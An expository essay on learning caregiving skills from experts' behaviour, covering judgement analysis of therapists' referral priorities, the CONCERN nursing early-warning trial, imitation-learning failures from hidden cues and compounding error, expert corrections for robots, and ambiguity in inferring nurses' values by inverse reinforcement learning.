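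The 88% shows that the doctors' prescribing was regular enough to carry over from real patients to paper ones, so erratic prescribing can't explain why their descriptions failed to predict it. The policies they described differed from the ones they followed, and may have come from their textbooks. A student would have learned more about how they prescribed by copying their prescriptions than by taking notes on their explanations.

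### Working out a policy from decisions

This kind of finding comes from judgement analysis, a statistical method for estimating from many decisions how much weight a person gives to each piece of information, or cue. The person only has to make decisions as usual.

Suppose that a therapist rates how urgently four people need to be seen, from 0 to 100.

| Client | Lives alone | Risk of suicide | Referred by a psychiatrist | Her rating |
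|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 20 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 50 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | 90 |

The two clients who live alone average 70 and the other two average 40, so living alone adds 30 points. A risk of suicide adds 40, because those averages are 75 and 35. Referral by a psychiatrist adds nothing, since both pairs average 55. Her policy is therefore:

*priority* = 20 + 30 × *lives alone* + 40 × *suicide risk* + 0 × *psychiatrist*,

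where each cue counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. She might sincerely believe that she gives weight to a psychiatrist's opinion, but in these ratings she gives it none.

The calculation works because the cues vary independently. If psychiatrists had referred both of the suicidal clients and neither of the others, nobody could have told which of the two facts had influenced her ratings. Recordings of ordinary care often have this problem, as with the two OpenRoboCare manikins. Four ratings are also too few to distinguish a policy from a passing mood. Researchers therefore collect dozens of ratings and use multiple regression, which can estimate the weights of many cues at once and tolerates some inconsistency.

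Judgement analysis amounts to behavioural cloning on a small scale, with the cues as the observation and the rating as the action. If the therapist's departures from the formula follow a bell curve of constant width, the usual way of fitting the weights is mathematically the same as behavioural cloning. Results from judgement analysis with health professionals are therefore direct evidence of what a simple imitator can learn from them.

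### Which clients should a therapist see first?

British community mental health teams receive more referrals than they can handle, and newly qualified occupational therapists have to learn whom to see first. Harries (2004), in *Occupational therapists' judgement of referral priorities*, gave 40 experienced therapists 120 invented referrals, 30 of which were repeats. Each referral listed nine facts, including the client's diagnosis, living situation and reason for referral. A computer had mixed the facts so that they were almost uncorrelated. The therapists marked each client's priority on a line from low to high.

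Across the group, the reason for referral, the client's history of violence (which included risk of suicide) and the diagnosis counted most. The therapists had a fair idea of their own policies. The weights they thought they had used correlated with the weights in their ratings at 0.61 on average, where 1 would be perfect self-knowledge. An earlier pilot with four therapists suggests why the correlation wasn't higher. All four had some idea of which facts mattered most to them, but they also believed they had used many others that had made little or no difference, and a student who asked them for advice would have heard about both.

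The pilot also showed how much a simple formula can miss. The fitted policies correlated with the therapists' ratings at between 0.65 and 0.77, so they accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation. Some of the rest came from the therapists' own inconsistency. When they rated the same referrals again, one therapist's new ratings correlated with her old ones at 0.87 and another's at only 0.3. An imitator trained on the second therapist would be more consistent than she is, because fitting a formula averages out her changes of mind. That is probably an improvement when the referrals are identical sheets of paper, but with real clients an apparent change of mind may be a response to something that nobody recorded.

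Harries found that the 40 therapists fell into four clusters with different policies. The clusters differed partly in how much of the therapists' work was specialist occupational therapy and how much was general care coordination. Those who did more specialist work gave particular weight to the diagnosis and the reason for referral. The ratings could not show which cluster was right. Harries chose to teach the policies that focused on how clients were managing in everyday life, because the professional body wanted therapists to use their specialist skills. The therapists' habits also came partly from jobs they had not designed. Harries and Gilhooly (2003), in *Identifying occupational therapists' referral priorities in community health*, report that half of the 40 felt their general responsibilities were too large. A machine trained on all 40 sets of ratings would have learned a blend of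 the four policies, including habits that many of the therapists might have wanted to drop.

Once researchers have extracted a policy, they can put it into words even if the experts could not. Harries showed the chosen policies to 37 students as graphs and descriptions, and the students then prioritised referrals significantly better. *Training novices to make expert, occupationally focused, community mental health referral decisions* (Harries and Gilhooly, 2011) also describes using experts' policies this way. A larger randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a decision-training aid on referral prioritization capacity* (2012), compared about 165 occupational therapy students. One group read an explanation of how a consensus of experts used the information in referrals, while the other was told to carry on. The trained students' ratings moved much closer to the experts' and were still close two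 weeks later, while the control group's remained poor.

The experts in these studies could only partly state what they knew, but a formula derived from their decisions and put into plain language helped other people decide as they did. That is strong evidence that unspoken judgement can be passed on. But the studies measured success by agreement with the experts, and nobody checked whether the clients whom the experts put first gained the most from being seen.

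### Learning from how nurses watch their patients

The CONCERN early warning system shows that useful signs of expert judgement can also be found in hospital records, which are messier than paper referrals. Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, said in KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* that the idea came from her early days in critical care. Nurses normally visit patients on a schedule, but they come more often and stay longer when they see a patient getting worse.

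Most warning systems use the values that nurses record, such as a high heart rate. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that mainly uses how often and when nurses record information. It counts measurements and comments over the previous 12 hours and separates those made at usual times from those made at unusual ones. It also uses what nurses mention in their notes and whether they have withheld a scheduled drug or given one prescribed only for use when needed.

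Comments on oxygen levels show why this can work. Nurses told the researchers that they often add such a comment when they keep having to turn up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading at normal. A system that used only the reading would detect no problem, but the extra comment suggests that the nurse is worried.

Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with two widely used scores based on vital signs. A high-risk rating from CONCERN predicted an emergency 48 hours later about as well as a high-risk rating from either of the other scores predicted one 6 hours later. The widely repeated claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning comes from this comparison of how well the ratings predict emergencies. It does not mean that every patient gets an alarm 42 hours sooner.

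*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that the team then ran in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The team randomly assigned 74 hospital units, half to CONCERN and half to usual care, and followed them for a year. On the CONCERN units, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated every hour. The hospitals kept their existing rules about when to call for help. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and left out patients who were receiving palliative care or had asked not to be resuscitated.

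| Outcome | CONCERN units compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Risk 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | Risk 24.9% higher |
| Average stay, before adjustment | 158 hours against 173 |
| Cardiac arrest, readmission within 30 days | No significant difference |

Few patients died in either group, so the absolute difference is smaller than the headline figure. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. The researchers also stopped following each patient at the first serious event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there did not count as a death. Because CONCERN led to more such moves, this could make its effect on deaths look larger than it was. But it can't explain most of the result. By the raw counts, the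 CONCERN units had about 60 more unplanned moves and about 130 fewer deaths than they would have had at the usual-care rates. A hospital also needs somewhere to put the extra intensive care patients, and Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

Telling a hospital what its own nurses already suspect may help if the warning also reaches doctors, as it does with CONCERN. Doctors can order treatment, and they might not have noticed how often the nurse was going back to the bedside. In an earlier trial, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), an automated system picked out patients who were almost nine times as likely to die as the rest, but notifying a nurse made no difference to how many died or went to intensive care, perhaps because the nurses already knew.

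CONCERN predicts what will happen to the patient, whereas an imitation learner would predict what the nurse will do next. Its developers could train it only because they knew which of some 217,000 past patients had deteriorated, so it did not learn from demonstrations alone. It also did not acquire the nurses' skill. It detects that a nurse is worried but has no access to the pallor or slow recovery that worried her, and its predictions would soon be worthless if the nurses left the ward. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses".

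The trial tested a whole package, including the display and the attention it drew, so it does not show how much the charting patterns alone reveal. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) isolated the patterns in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, using records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from hospitals across the United States. They tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead and scored each method on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching the patients who deteriorate and avoiding false alarms. A vital-sign score got 0.16, the frequency of nurses' observations got 0.19, and a model with both got 0.25. The nurses' behaviour and the vital signs therefore each contained information the other lacked. Even the combined model caught only 28% of the patients who deteriorated, and about three in four of its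 alarms were false. Some of the signal may not reflect intuition, because nurses also check a patient more often when a doctor orders it.

### Is expert intuition worth copying?

A method that recovers an expert's judgement also recovers its faults. Benner's stages imply that expert nurses' intuition is the best thing to copy. Militello expected experts to assess babies differently from newer nurses. Fourteen of her nurses were nominated experts with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five had between one and three years there. To her surprise, the two groups used much the same strategies. She suggested that two years may be enough to learn them, or that her newer nurses were not new enough. Five people are also too few to reveal anything but a large difference. But the result doesn't support the idea that experts assess this disease in a way their juniors can't.

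Her interviews could not show whose hunches were more often right, because she collected memorable cases and did not count hits and misses. This is a common gap. Vermeulen, Lavoie and colleagues (2024), in *Intuition in Occupational Therapists' Clinical Reasoning*, found only 22 studies of the subject. Eight were theoretical articles, and fewer than a quarter took a quantitative approach. They note that some writers in medicine treat intuition as the mark of an expert and others as a source of error; both can be right, depending on the task.

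Feedback probably explains much of the difference. The psychologist James Shanteau points out that weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, become fairly consistent both individually and as a group. Clinicians rarely get such clear answers. A therapist who moves a client to the top of the waiting list never learns how the client would have managed with a longer wait. A nurse who predicts that a patient will die by evening learns that day whether the prediction was right. On this argument, intuitions about imminent collapse deserve more trust than intuitions about who will benefit from therapy, even when the same person has both and feels equally sure of them.

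Accurate judgement can also depend on where the expert works. Tape and colleagues (1991) found that doctors in Nebraska judged the probability of pneumonia more accurately than doctors in Illinois or Virginia. The Nebraska patients' symptoms were more closely related to what the X-rays later showed, and their doctors used the symptoms in a way that suited those patients. A machine that copied the Nebraska doctors perfectly would probably do worse if it were used in Virginia.

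Experts may also rely on experience because they have nothing better. Ominyi, Eze and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Evidence-Based Practice in Critical Care Nursing*, spent eight months studying critical care at two English hospitals. At one, nurses combined their intuition with up-to-date guidelines and regular training. At the other, they relied heavily on experience because the printed guidelines were out of date and formal training was scarce. A machine trained on recordings from the second hospital would learn ways of coping with bad management along with any tacit expertise.

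### When copying is enough

The successes with paper cases depended on conditions that ordinary care seldom meets. Everything the therapists could use to judge a referral was printed on the sheet, so no reason for a decision could be missing from the record. The cues varied separately, each therapist made dozens of comparable decisions, and each decision was a single mark on a line. When a caring task comes close to these conditions, as in sorting referrals or choosing among standard drugs, a learner can probably recover most of an expert's regular policy from decisions alone, including parts the expert would misdescribe. Models more flexible than a weighted sum could also capture judgements in which one fact changes the meaning of another, though they would need more examples.

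Noticing that a patient is getting worse meets fewer of these conditions, because the nurse sees things that never reach the chart. CONCERN got around this by using a later event that showed whether the worry was justified. That works for death and cardiac arrest, which hospitals record reliably. It would be much harder for humiliation, loneliness or a patient's slow loss of confidence, which a good carer is often trying to prevent. When experts want different things for their clients, as the four clusters of therapists did, no amount of data can settle which of them to follow, so someone has to choose, as Harries did.

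## What happens when the learner cannot perceive what the caregiver perceives?

A machine that copies a therapist can read everything she reads in a printed referral. At a bedside, however, a nurse may act on the feel of a patient's skin, the smell of a wound or her memory of how the patient looked yesterday, and the learner may have none of this information. This gap is the simplest technical reason why copying loses part of a skill, and it makes other problems with copying worse.

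### Averaging over hidden states

Suppose a hundred patients have normal charts. Ten of them have clammy skin, which can be a sign of collapse, and the nurse calls for help only for those ten. A model trained to copy the nurse, but given only the charts, has a hundred identical observations, ten followed by a call and ninety followed by no call.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what a clone learns in this position. It ends up with the expert's policy averaged over the hidden states, given what it observes:

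π_clone(*a* | *o*) = Σ P(*s* | *o*) × π_expert(*a* | *s*), summed over every state *s* that looks like *o* to the learner.

Here *s* is the whole situation as the expert perceives it, *o* is the part that the learner observes, and P(*s* | *o*) is how often that situation lies behind that observation. The ward has two hidden states, clammy and not clammy, so:

P(call | normal chart) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

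The clone therefore calls for help for one patient in ten, chosen at random. On average it makes ten calls, as many as the nurse, so a manager who checked only the number of calls would notice nothing wrong. But only one of the ten calls is right, and nine sick patients get no help.

Some systems always pick the likeliest action instead of copying the proportions. A clone built this way never calls, so it agrees with the nurse on 90 patients in 100 but misses everyone she would call about. The clone that calls at random agrees with her on only 82, so a test of agreement would rank it lower. More recordings would not help either clone, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. A million more charts would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise.

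A clone can even do worse than a learner that never saw an expert. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with four doors. The first is worth one point and opens with a code that a player can find by trial and error. Of the other three, one wins two points and the other two each lose two points. An expert who knows which door wins two points always opens it. Her clone, which doesn't know, opens one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, when it could have worked out the code and taken the safe point.

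*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) traces this failure to experts who already know the answer and so never demonstrate how to find it. A nurse with her hand on a patient's arm doesn't need to ask whether he feels faint, so the recordings lack the question that a learner without hands most needs to copy. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) proposes withholding information from the demonstrators so that they have to explore while being recorded. A nurse could work through a video link with only the learner's camera and chart. She would probably ask more questions, but the recordings would then show nothing of what she can do by touch.

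### When a hidden cause does no harm

Some cues hidden from the learner make no difference to the person receiving care. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out which ones do. In their example, a driver watches the tail lights of the car in front while a drone films the road from above and records only speeds and positions. In their tiny model of this, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the driver always acts correctly and scores 1. A perfect copy of her recorded behaviour scores 0.5, because without the tail light her choices look like coin tosses.

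Their test starts from a diagram of what causes what. Copying is sure to match the expert's results if the learner observes enough to block every link between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. If no set of observations does this, the diagram alone can't guarantee success. The clammy skin example fails the test because one illness causes both the nurse's call and the patient's collapse. But suppose the nurse starts a wash with whichever arm is nearer the sink, and the sink is out of shot. The sink's position affects her choice but not the patient, so a clone that picked arms at random, choosing each as often as she does, would serve patients just as well.

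Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also found a method that works in some cases that fail the test. If an action affects the outcome only through something that the recordings measure, the learner can try to reproduce that measurement instead of the action. If the way a nurse positions her patients mattered only through the pressure on their heels, a machine could aim for the same pattern of pressures. But positioning also affects comfort and whether the patient can see the door. The method also requires someone who understands the task to supply the diagram.

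Earlier events can also reveal part of what is hidden from the learner. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate facts that the expert knows but the record omits from disturbances that nobody knew about. In their airline pricing example, the experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, but not about fluctuations in running costs. Their method uses the history of each case to estimate the omitted facts and removes the misleading effect of the disturbances. It works only if the disturbances die away after a known time and their effect is added to the expert's action. Even then, it recovers only the best approximation of the expert's policy that the history allows.

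### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

A nurse's past actions are good evidence about a patient, as the CONCERN system showed with nurses' charting. Once a clone takes over, the past actions are its own and no longer provide that evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term self-delusion for the error of treating them as evidence anyway. They explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on her choices, but not told where the prize is, has to pick at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in its training data, the model predicts a prize with certainty once it has picked, though the correct probability is still one half.

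The same thing would happen on the ward to a clone that calls at random and keeps a log of what it has done. In the nurse's records, every call follows clammy skin. After the clone's own call, its model gives:

P(ill | call) = 1, when the right figure is P(ill | do(call)) = P(ill) = 0.1.

The "do" marks an action that the learner took without knowing what the expert knew. The opposite error, taking a log with no call as proof that the patient is well, is more dangerous because the clone would go on to treat nine of the ten sick patients as healthy.

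Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which provide evidence about what follows them but not about what came before. In their words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The calculation requires knowing which facts caused the expert's actions, and a record of what she did may not show this. The error also disappears if the learner's observations reveal the hidden fact.

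### More sensors can help or mislead

A skin sensor would solve the problem of the hundred charts. Clammy and dry patients would no longer look alike to the clone, so the formula would have nothing to average and the clone would call for the right ten. In a simulated search task, Weihs and colleagues found that a student learned a better policy when its teacher's view was closest to its own. Yesterday's conversation is harder to supply, and even the five kinds of data in OpenRoboCare would not include it.

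More information can also make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two clones that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first clone learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the clone fails to brake for pedestrians. The second clone can't see the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

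A hospital camera could cause the same confusion if it filmed a wall light that comes on when someone calls the emergency team. A clone could match nearly every recorded call by relying on the light, but it would then never be the first to call.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the clone observed. The clones predicted held-out recordings almost perfectly but needed many more demonstrations to play well, or failed completely. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A clone that could see the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that couldn't, but it drove only a little over half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim found a related trap in simulations based on highway data. When they let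 a clone see a car braking in the next lane, the mismatch between its results and the expert's rose from 0.0018 to 0.2937, where 0 is a perfect match.

De Haan and colleagues trained policies for every possible set of causes. To find the true set, they either asked the expert about situations where the policies disagreed or ran the policies to see which scored best. Running the policies worked within tens of attempts on the two control tasks, but asking the expert was ineffective on the Atari games. Both methods need more than demonstrations, and the team tested them only in fairly simple simulations.

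*GABRIL* (2025) describes a remedy that stays closer to demonstrations, using recordings of where the human looked to steer the clone towards the same parts of the image. The glasses that the OpenRoboCare therapists wore would supply such data, but gaze reveals little about a decision a therapist makes by touch. Causal confusion remains common in robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard" and lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

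### How small errors grow

Most of the failures described so far could occur in a single decision. But dressing someone takes many movements, and each one changes what the learner sees next. Suppose a clone pushes the woman's hand slightly too far to one side and the cuff of her cardigan catches on her thumb. Skilled therapists rarely let that happen, so the recordings contain no example of how to free it. The clone's next movement is a guess and may make things worse.

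Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound for this problem. If a clone errs with probability ε at each step in the situations that the expert meets, then over a task of *T* steps:

extra cost ≤ *T*² × ε,

where one step can cost at most 1. With 50 movements and an error rate of 1%, the clone makes half a slip per attempt on average. In the worst case each slip ruins up to 50 movements, so the bound is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the clone could recover from any slip within two movements, the cost would be about 1.

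Later work shows that long tasks do not always require so many more demonstrations. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the log-probability rule that most systems use. They assumed that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and applies one policy throughout the task. If the expert is also consistent, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. If the score for the whole task has a fixed maximum, the number need not grow with length at all. Their clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player did about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

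The hidden cue breaks Foster and colleagues' main assumption, because no policy that reads only charts can match a nurse who feels skin. They note that error can then grow with task length again. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) observed this in *To Distill or Decide?*. Their experts controlled simulated bodies with full knowledge of each body's state, while the clones had only partial observations. The clones' errors grew strongly as the tasks went from 50 to 450 steps. Song and colleagues suggest that this mismatch, more than a shortage of data, may be the main reason cloning gets worse over long tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) provides similar evidence. In its experiments, whether the experts acted on anything besides the current state, such as memory, mattered more than how far errors compounded.

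Foster and colleagues' guarantee suits choices between distinct options, such as whether to call, but in physical care a push can vary by any amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with such actions a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert moves smoothly and the system settles by itself after a nudge. The demonstrations can fit two different systems equally well, and a policy that copies the expert closely may steady one and destabilise the other.

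The proof applies to clones with simple, smooth policies. Simchowitz and colleagues show that clones can avoid the problem by committing to several movements at a time (action chunking) or by using diffusion models, which can represent several possible movements at once. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent it. A limp arm on a pillow settles by itself, but a person halfway out of a chair may not. When the system does not settle by itself, exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

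*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) confirms that chunking works when the system settles by itself. It also recommends slightly disturbing some demonstrations so that the recordings show the expert recovering. A therapist could fumble a manikin's sleeve on purpose, but doing this to a patient would be unkind and sometimes dangerous.

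### Correcting the learner's own attempts

Ross and colleagues' answer to compounding error was to let the clone make its mistakes and have the expert correct them. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), goes as follows in its simplest form:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
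4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone on everything.
5. Repeat, and keep the clone that does best in testing.

The clone has caught a cuff on a thumb, so the expert now shows how to free it. The bound on the extra cost falls to about *u* × *T* × ε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small, but if one mistake can break a hip, *u* is large and the guarantee is much weaker.

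Robot engineers usually have the operator take control when the robot is about to fail. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can first return the robot to any point in the previous five seconds, so the correction starts before the error grows. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, let the operator nudge the robot while it keeps moving, and train the robot on the forces as well as the movements.

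*I3L* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of corrections with further demonstrations. Policies trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 25.6% of attempts, averaged over eight tasks. A hundred more demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while a hundred corrections raised it to 93.9%. *RaC* (2025) reports that on difficult tasks, such as those with soft objects, robots trained only on demonstrations level off far short of perfect, even with thousands of examples. When trained with recordings of recoveries and corrections, its robots beat the previous best results on tasks such as hanging up a shirt, using a tenth of the data. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) likewise finds that in clothes folding, extra demonstrations brought less and less improvement while corrections kept helping.

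Two other projects report gains over successive rounds. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), software generated the corrections for the points where the robot had failed, using models trained on videos of people. *ROVE* (2026) combined human interventions with a humanoid robot's own practice.

| Project | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I3L* | Eight manipulation tasks | 25.6% success | 93.9% |
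| *Learning from Failure* | Five tasks on a mobile robot | 41.3% success | 85.3% |
| *ROVE* | Wiping a whiteboard | 45.0% success | 80.0% |
| *ROVE* | Putting bread in a toaster | 56.7% success | 86.7% |

Only *I3L* compares corrections with the same number of extra demonstrations, so the other gains may come partly from extra data. Corrections can also introduce false cues. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a robot needed corrections to fold cardboard boxes well. The demonstrations came from inside a cage and the corrections from outside it. When trained on the operator's interventions alone, the policy could use the presence of the cage as a cue, and it performed worse.

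In all these projects the robots handled objects. A failed attempt at folding a box wastes a box, and an operator can return a robot arm to where it was five seconds earlier, but nobody can undo a patient's fall. Shao and colleagues add that in many fields no expert is available to answer a learner's questions. A hospital could have a therapist correct a robot as it practices on a manikin, but the manikin would again lack the most important cues.

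Corrections also do little about the hidden cue. If the nurse reviewed the clone's decisions on the hundred patients, she would mark ten charts "call" and ninety "don't call", but the charts would still be identical. Song and colleagues proved that when hidden conditions keep changing at random, some of this error can remain even with DAgger, no matter how much of the past the learner considers.

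### Practice with feedback

A learner that gets a score for its results can discover actions that the expert never needed. Weihs and colleagues built a training method in which the learner copies the expert where it can confidently predict her actions from its own observations, and learns by trial and error elsewhere. The method did better than either imitation or trial and error alone across a set of simulated tasks that included the four doors. *ROVE* found that a robot improved more when it learned from both its failures and its successes than when it copied only the good attempts.

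Learning by practice requires failures and a score that reflects what matters. A robot can practice wiping a whiteboard because the board is visibly clean or not, and the robot can wipe it badly a hundred times without doing harm. On the ward, a clone would learn from its mistakes only after patients had collapsed. Even then, it could not tell from identical charts which ten patients were ill. At most, it could learn to get more information before deciding, by asking each patient how he feels or sending someone to touch his skin.

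## Can a learner tell what caregivers value from what they do?

Even a learner that could feel a patient's skin and remember yesterday's conversation would have to work out what the nurse was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from her behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit many goals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and identified it as a key difficulty.

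The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything. Under this reward no behaviour is better than any other, so whatever the nurse does counts as optimal, whether kind or cruel. Engineers can tell a learner to reject it, but other wrong rewards are harder to exclude.

### Goals that lead to the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour as it was. The best known is potential shaping:

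*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here *s* is the situation before an action *a*, and *s′* is the situation after. The discount rate γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be almost any function that assigns a number to each situation.

Suppose a therapist cares only about getting the cardigan on, which is worth 10 points. Give the halfway stage, with one arm in its sleeve, a Φ of 6 and every other stage a Φ of 0, and set γ to 1. Getting the first arm in now earns 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 points, and finishing earns 10 + 0 − 6 = 4, so the total is still 10. If the arm slips out again, the 6 points are lost, so repeatedly putting it in and taking it out gains nothing. A learner could conclude that the therapist values having one arm in a sleeve for its own sake, and it could not be proved wrong from any recording of her. The mistake is harmless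 for a learner that only has to dress people, because the same actions are best under both reward functions.

A more dangerous change is possible when an action can turn out in several ways. The learner can then move reward from one outcome to another, provided that the average stays the same. Suppose a nurse offers patients a short walk, which half of them enjoy and half find exhausting. If enjoyment is worth 10 and exhaustion 0, a walk is worth 5 on average. If the values are swapped, a walk is still worth 5, so the nurse would behave the same way with either set of values. But on a ward of fitter patients, where nine in ten enjoy walking, a walk is worth 9 with the first set and only 1 with the second. A learner that has inferred the second set may stop offering walks there, even though most patients would enjoy them. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the new setting differs from the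 old one in enough places, almost any behaviour could be optimal under the learned reward.

A demonstrator's slips can reduce the ambiguity. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the best action and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the simplest version, with two options:

P(wait) / P(help) = exp(β × (*value of waiting* − *value of helping*)),

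where β measures how reliably the person acts on her values. Take a therapist who waits in 80 of 100 identical moments and helps in 20, and suppose that the 20 really are slips and not responses to something hidden. The ratio is 4, so waiting is worth 1.39/β more than helping. If the learner knows β, it has learned how much she prefers waiting as well as which option she prefers. Skalse and colleagues showed that potential shaping and the shifting of reward between outcomes are then the only ambiguities left. A demonstrator who never slips reveals only which actions are best, and that fits a much wider range of goals.

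Most of this ambiguity is harmless when the learner will work in the same setting as the demonstrator. But people usually want to know the demonstrator's goals so that a machine can act well in settings where her habits no longer apply.

### A nurse with thirty minutes

Suppose a nurse has 30 minutes before her next duty. Giving out medicines takes 20 minutes, changing a wound dressing takes 10, and sitting with a frightened patient takes 15. Every day she does the medicines and the dressing. What can a learner infer about how much she values keeping the patient company?

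Call the values of the three tasks *m*, *d* and *c*, and assume that they add up and that spare time is worth nothing. A learner that doesn't know about the time limit thinks she could have done all three. She left out company, so:

*m* + *d* ≥ *m* + *d* + *c*, which means *c* ≤ 0.

This uninformed learner concludes that company is worthless or worse. An informed learner knows about the 30 minutes. It sees that the only other pair of tasks she could have fitted in was the dressing and company, at 25 minutes. So:

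*m* + *d* ≥ *d* + *c*, which means *c* ≤ *m*.

The learner can infer only that company is worth no more than the medicines. If the medicines are worth 10, company could be worth 9, 0, or a negative number.

If each learner now has 45 minutes, enough for all three tasks, the uninformed learner gives out the medicines, changes the dressing and stops, leaving the patient alone and frightened for the last 15 minutes. The informed learner can't tell from its data whether the nurse values comforting patients. It will sit with the patient if it started out believing that comforting people is probably good, but if it started with no opinion, it still has none. A thousand more recordings of 30-minute rounds would not help, because a nurse who wants to sit with her patients and one who dislikes them would produce the same recordings.

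Recordings made under different time limits would help, as long as the nurse does what she thinks best.

| Time available | Combinations of two or more tasks that fit | What her choice would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Medicines and dressing; dressing and company | Whether she puts medicines or company first |
| 35 minutes | Any two tasks | Which task she would give up first |
| 45 minutes | All three tasks | Whether she thinks company is worth anything |

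Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several settings, since most kinds of data from a single setting are ambiguous in similar ways.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied mistakes like the uninformed learner's, in which a machine is wrong about what a person could have done. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packets, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

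In simulations of such mistakes, a robot learned from routes across a grid with patches of lava. The mistake usually did not change the robot's later behavior. The worst losses came when the robot both overlooked options the person had and assumed she had others she lacked, including the best one. In the most extreme cases, the person chose the best of several bad options, but the robot took it for the worst choice available and learned the opposite of what she wanted.

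Hospital nurses often lack time for all the care their patients need. *'Care left undone' during nursing shifts* (Ball and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 2,917 registered nurses on 401 wards in 46 English hospitals. The nurses marked which of 13 activities had been necessary on their last shift but left undone for lack of time, and 86% marked at least one. The most common was comforting or talking with patients (66%), followed by educating patients (52%) and updating care plans (47%). Pain relief and treatments were among the least often missed. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of nursing care left undone in European hospitals* (Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2014) analysed answers from 33,659 nurses in 12 countries. Comforting or talking with patients was again the most common, at 53%.

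A learner that watched those shifts without knowing how rushed they were could easily conclude that nurses don't think talking to patients is worth the time. Yet the nurses had marked it as necessary. They were reporting from memory and may have wanted to sound caring, but both surveys found that nurses with fewer patients left less undone. This gives some support to their explanation that they lacked time, although a survey can't prove it.

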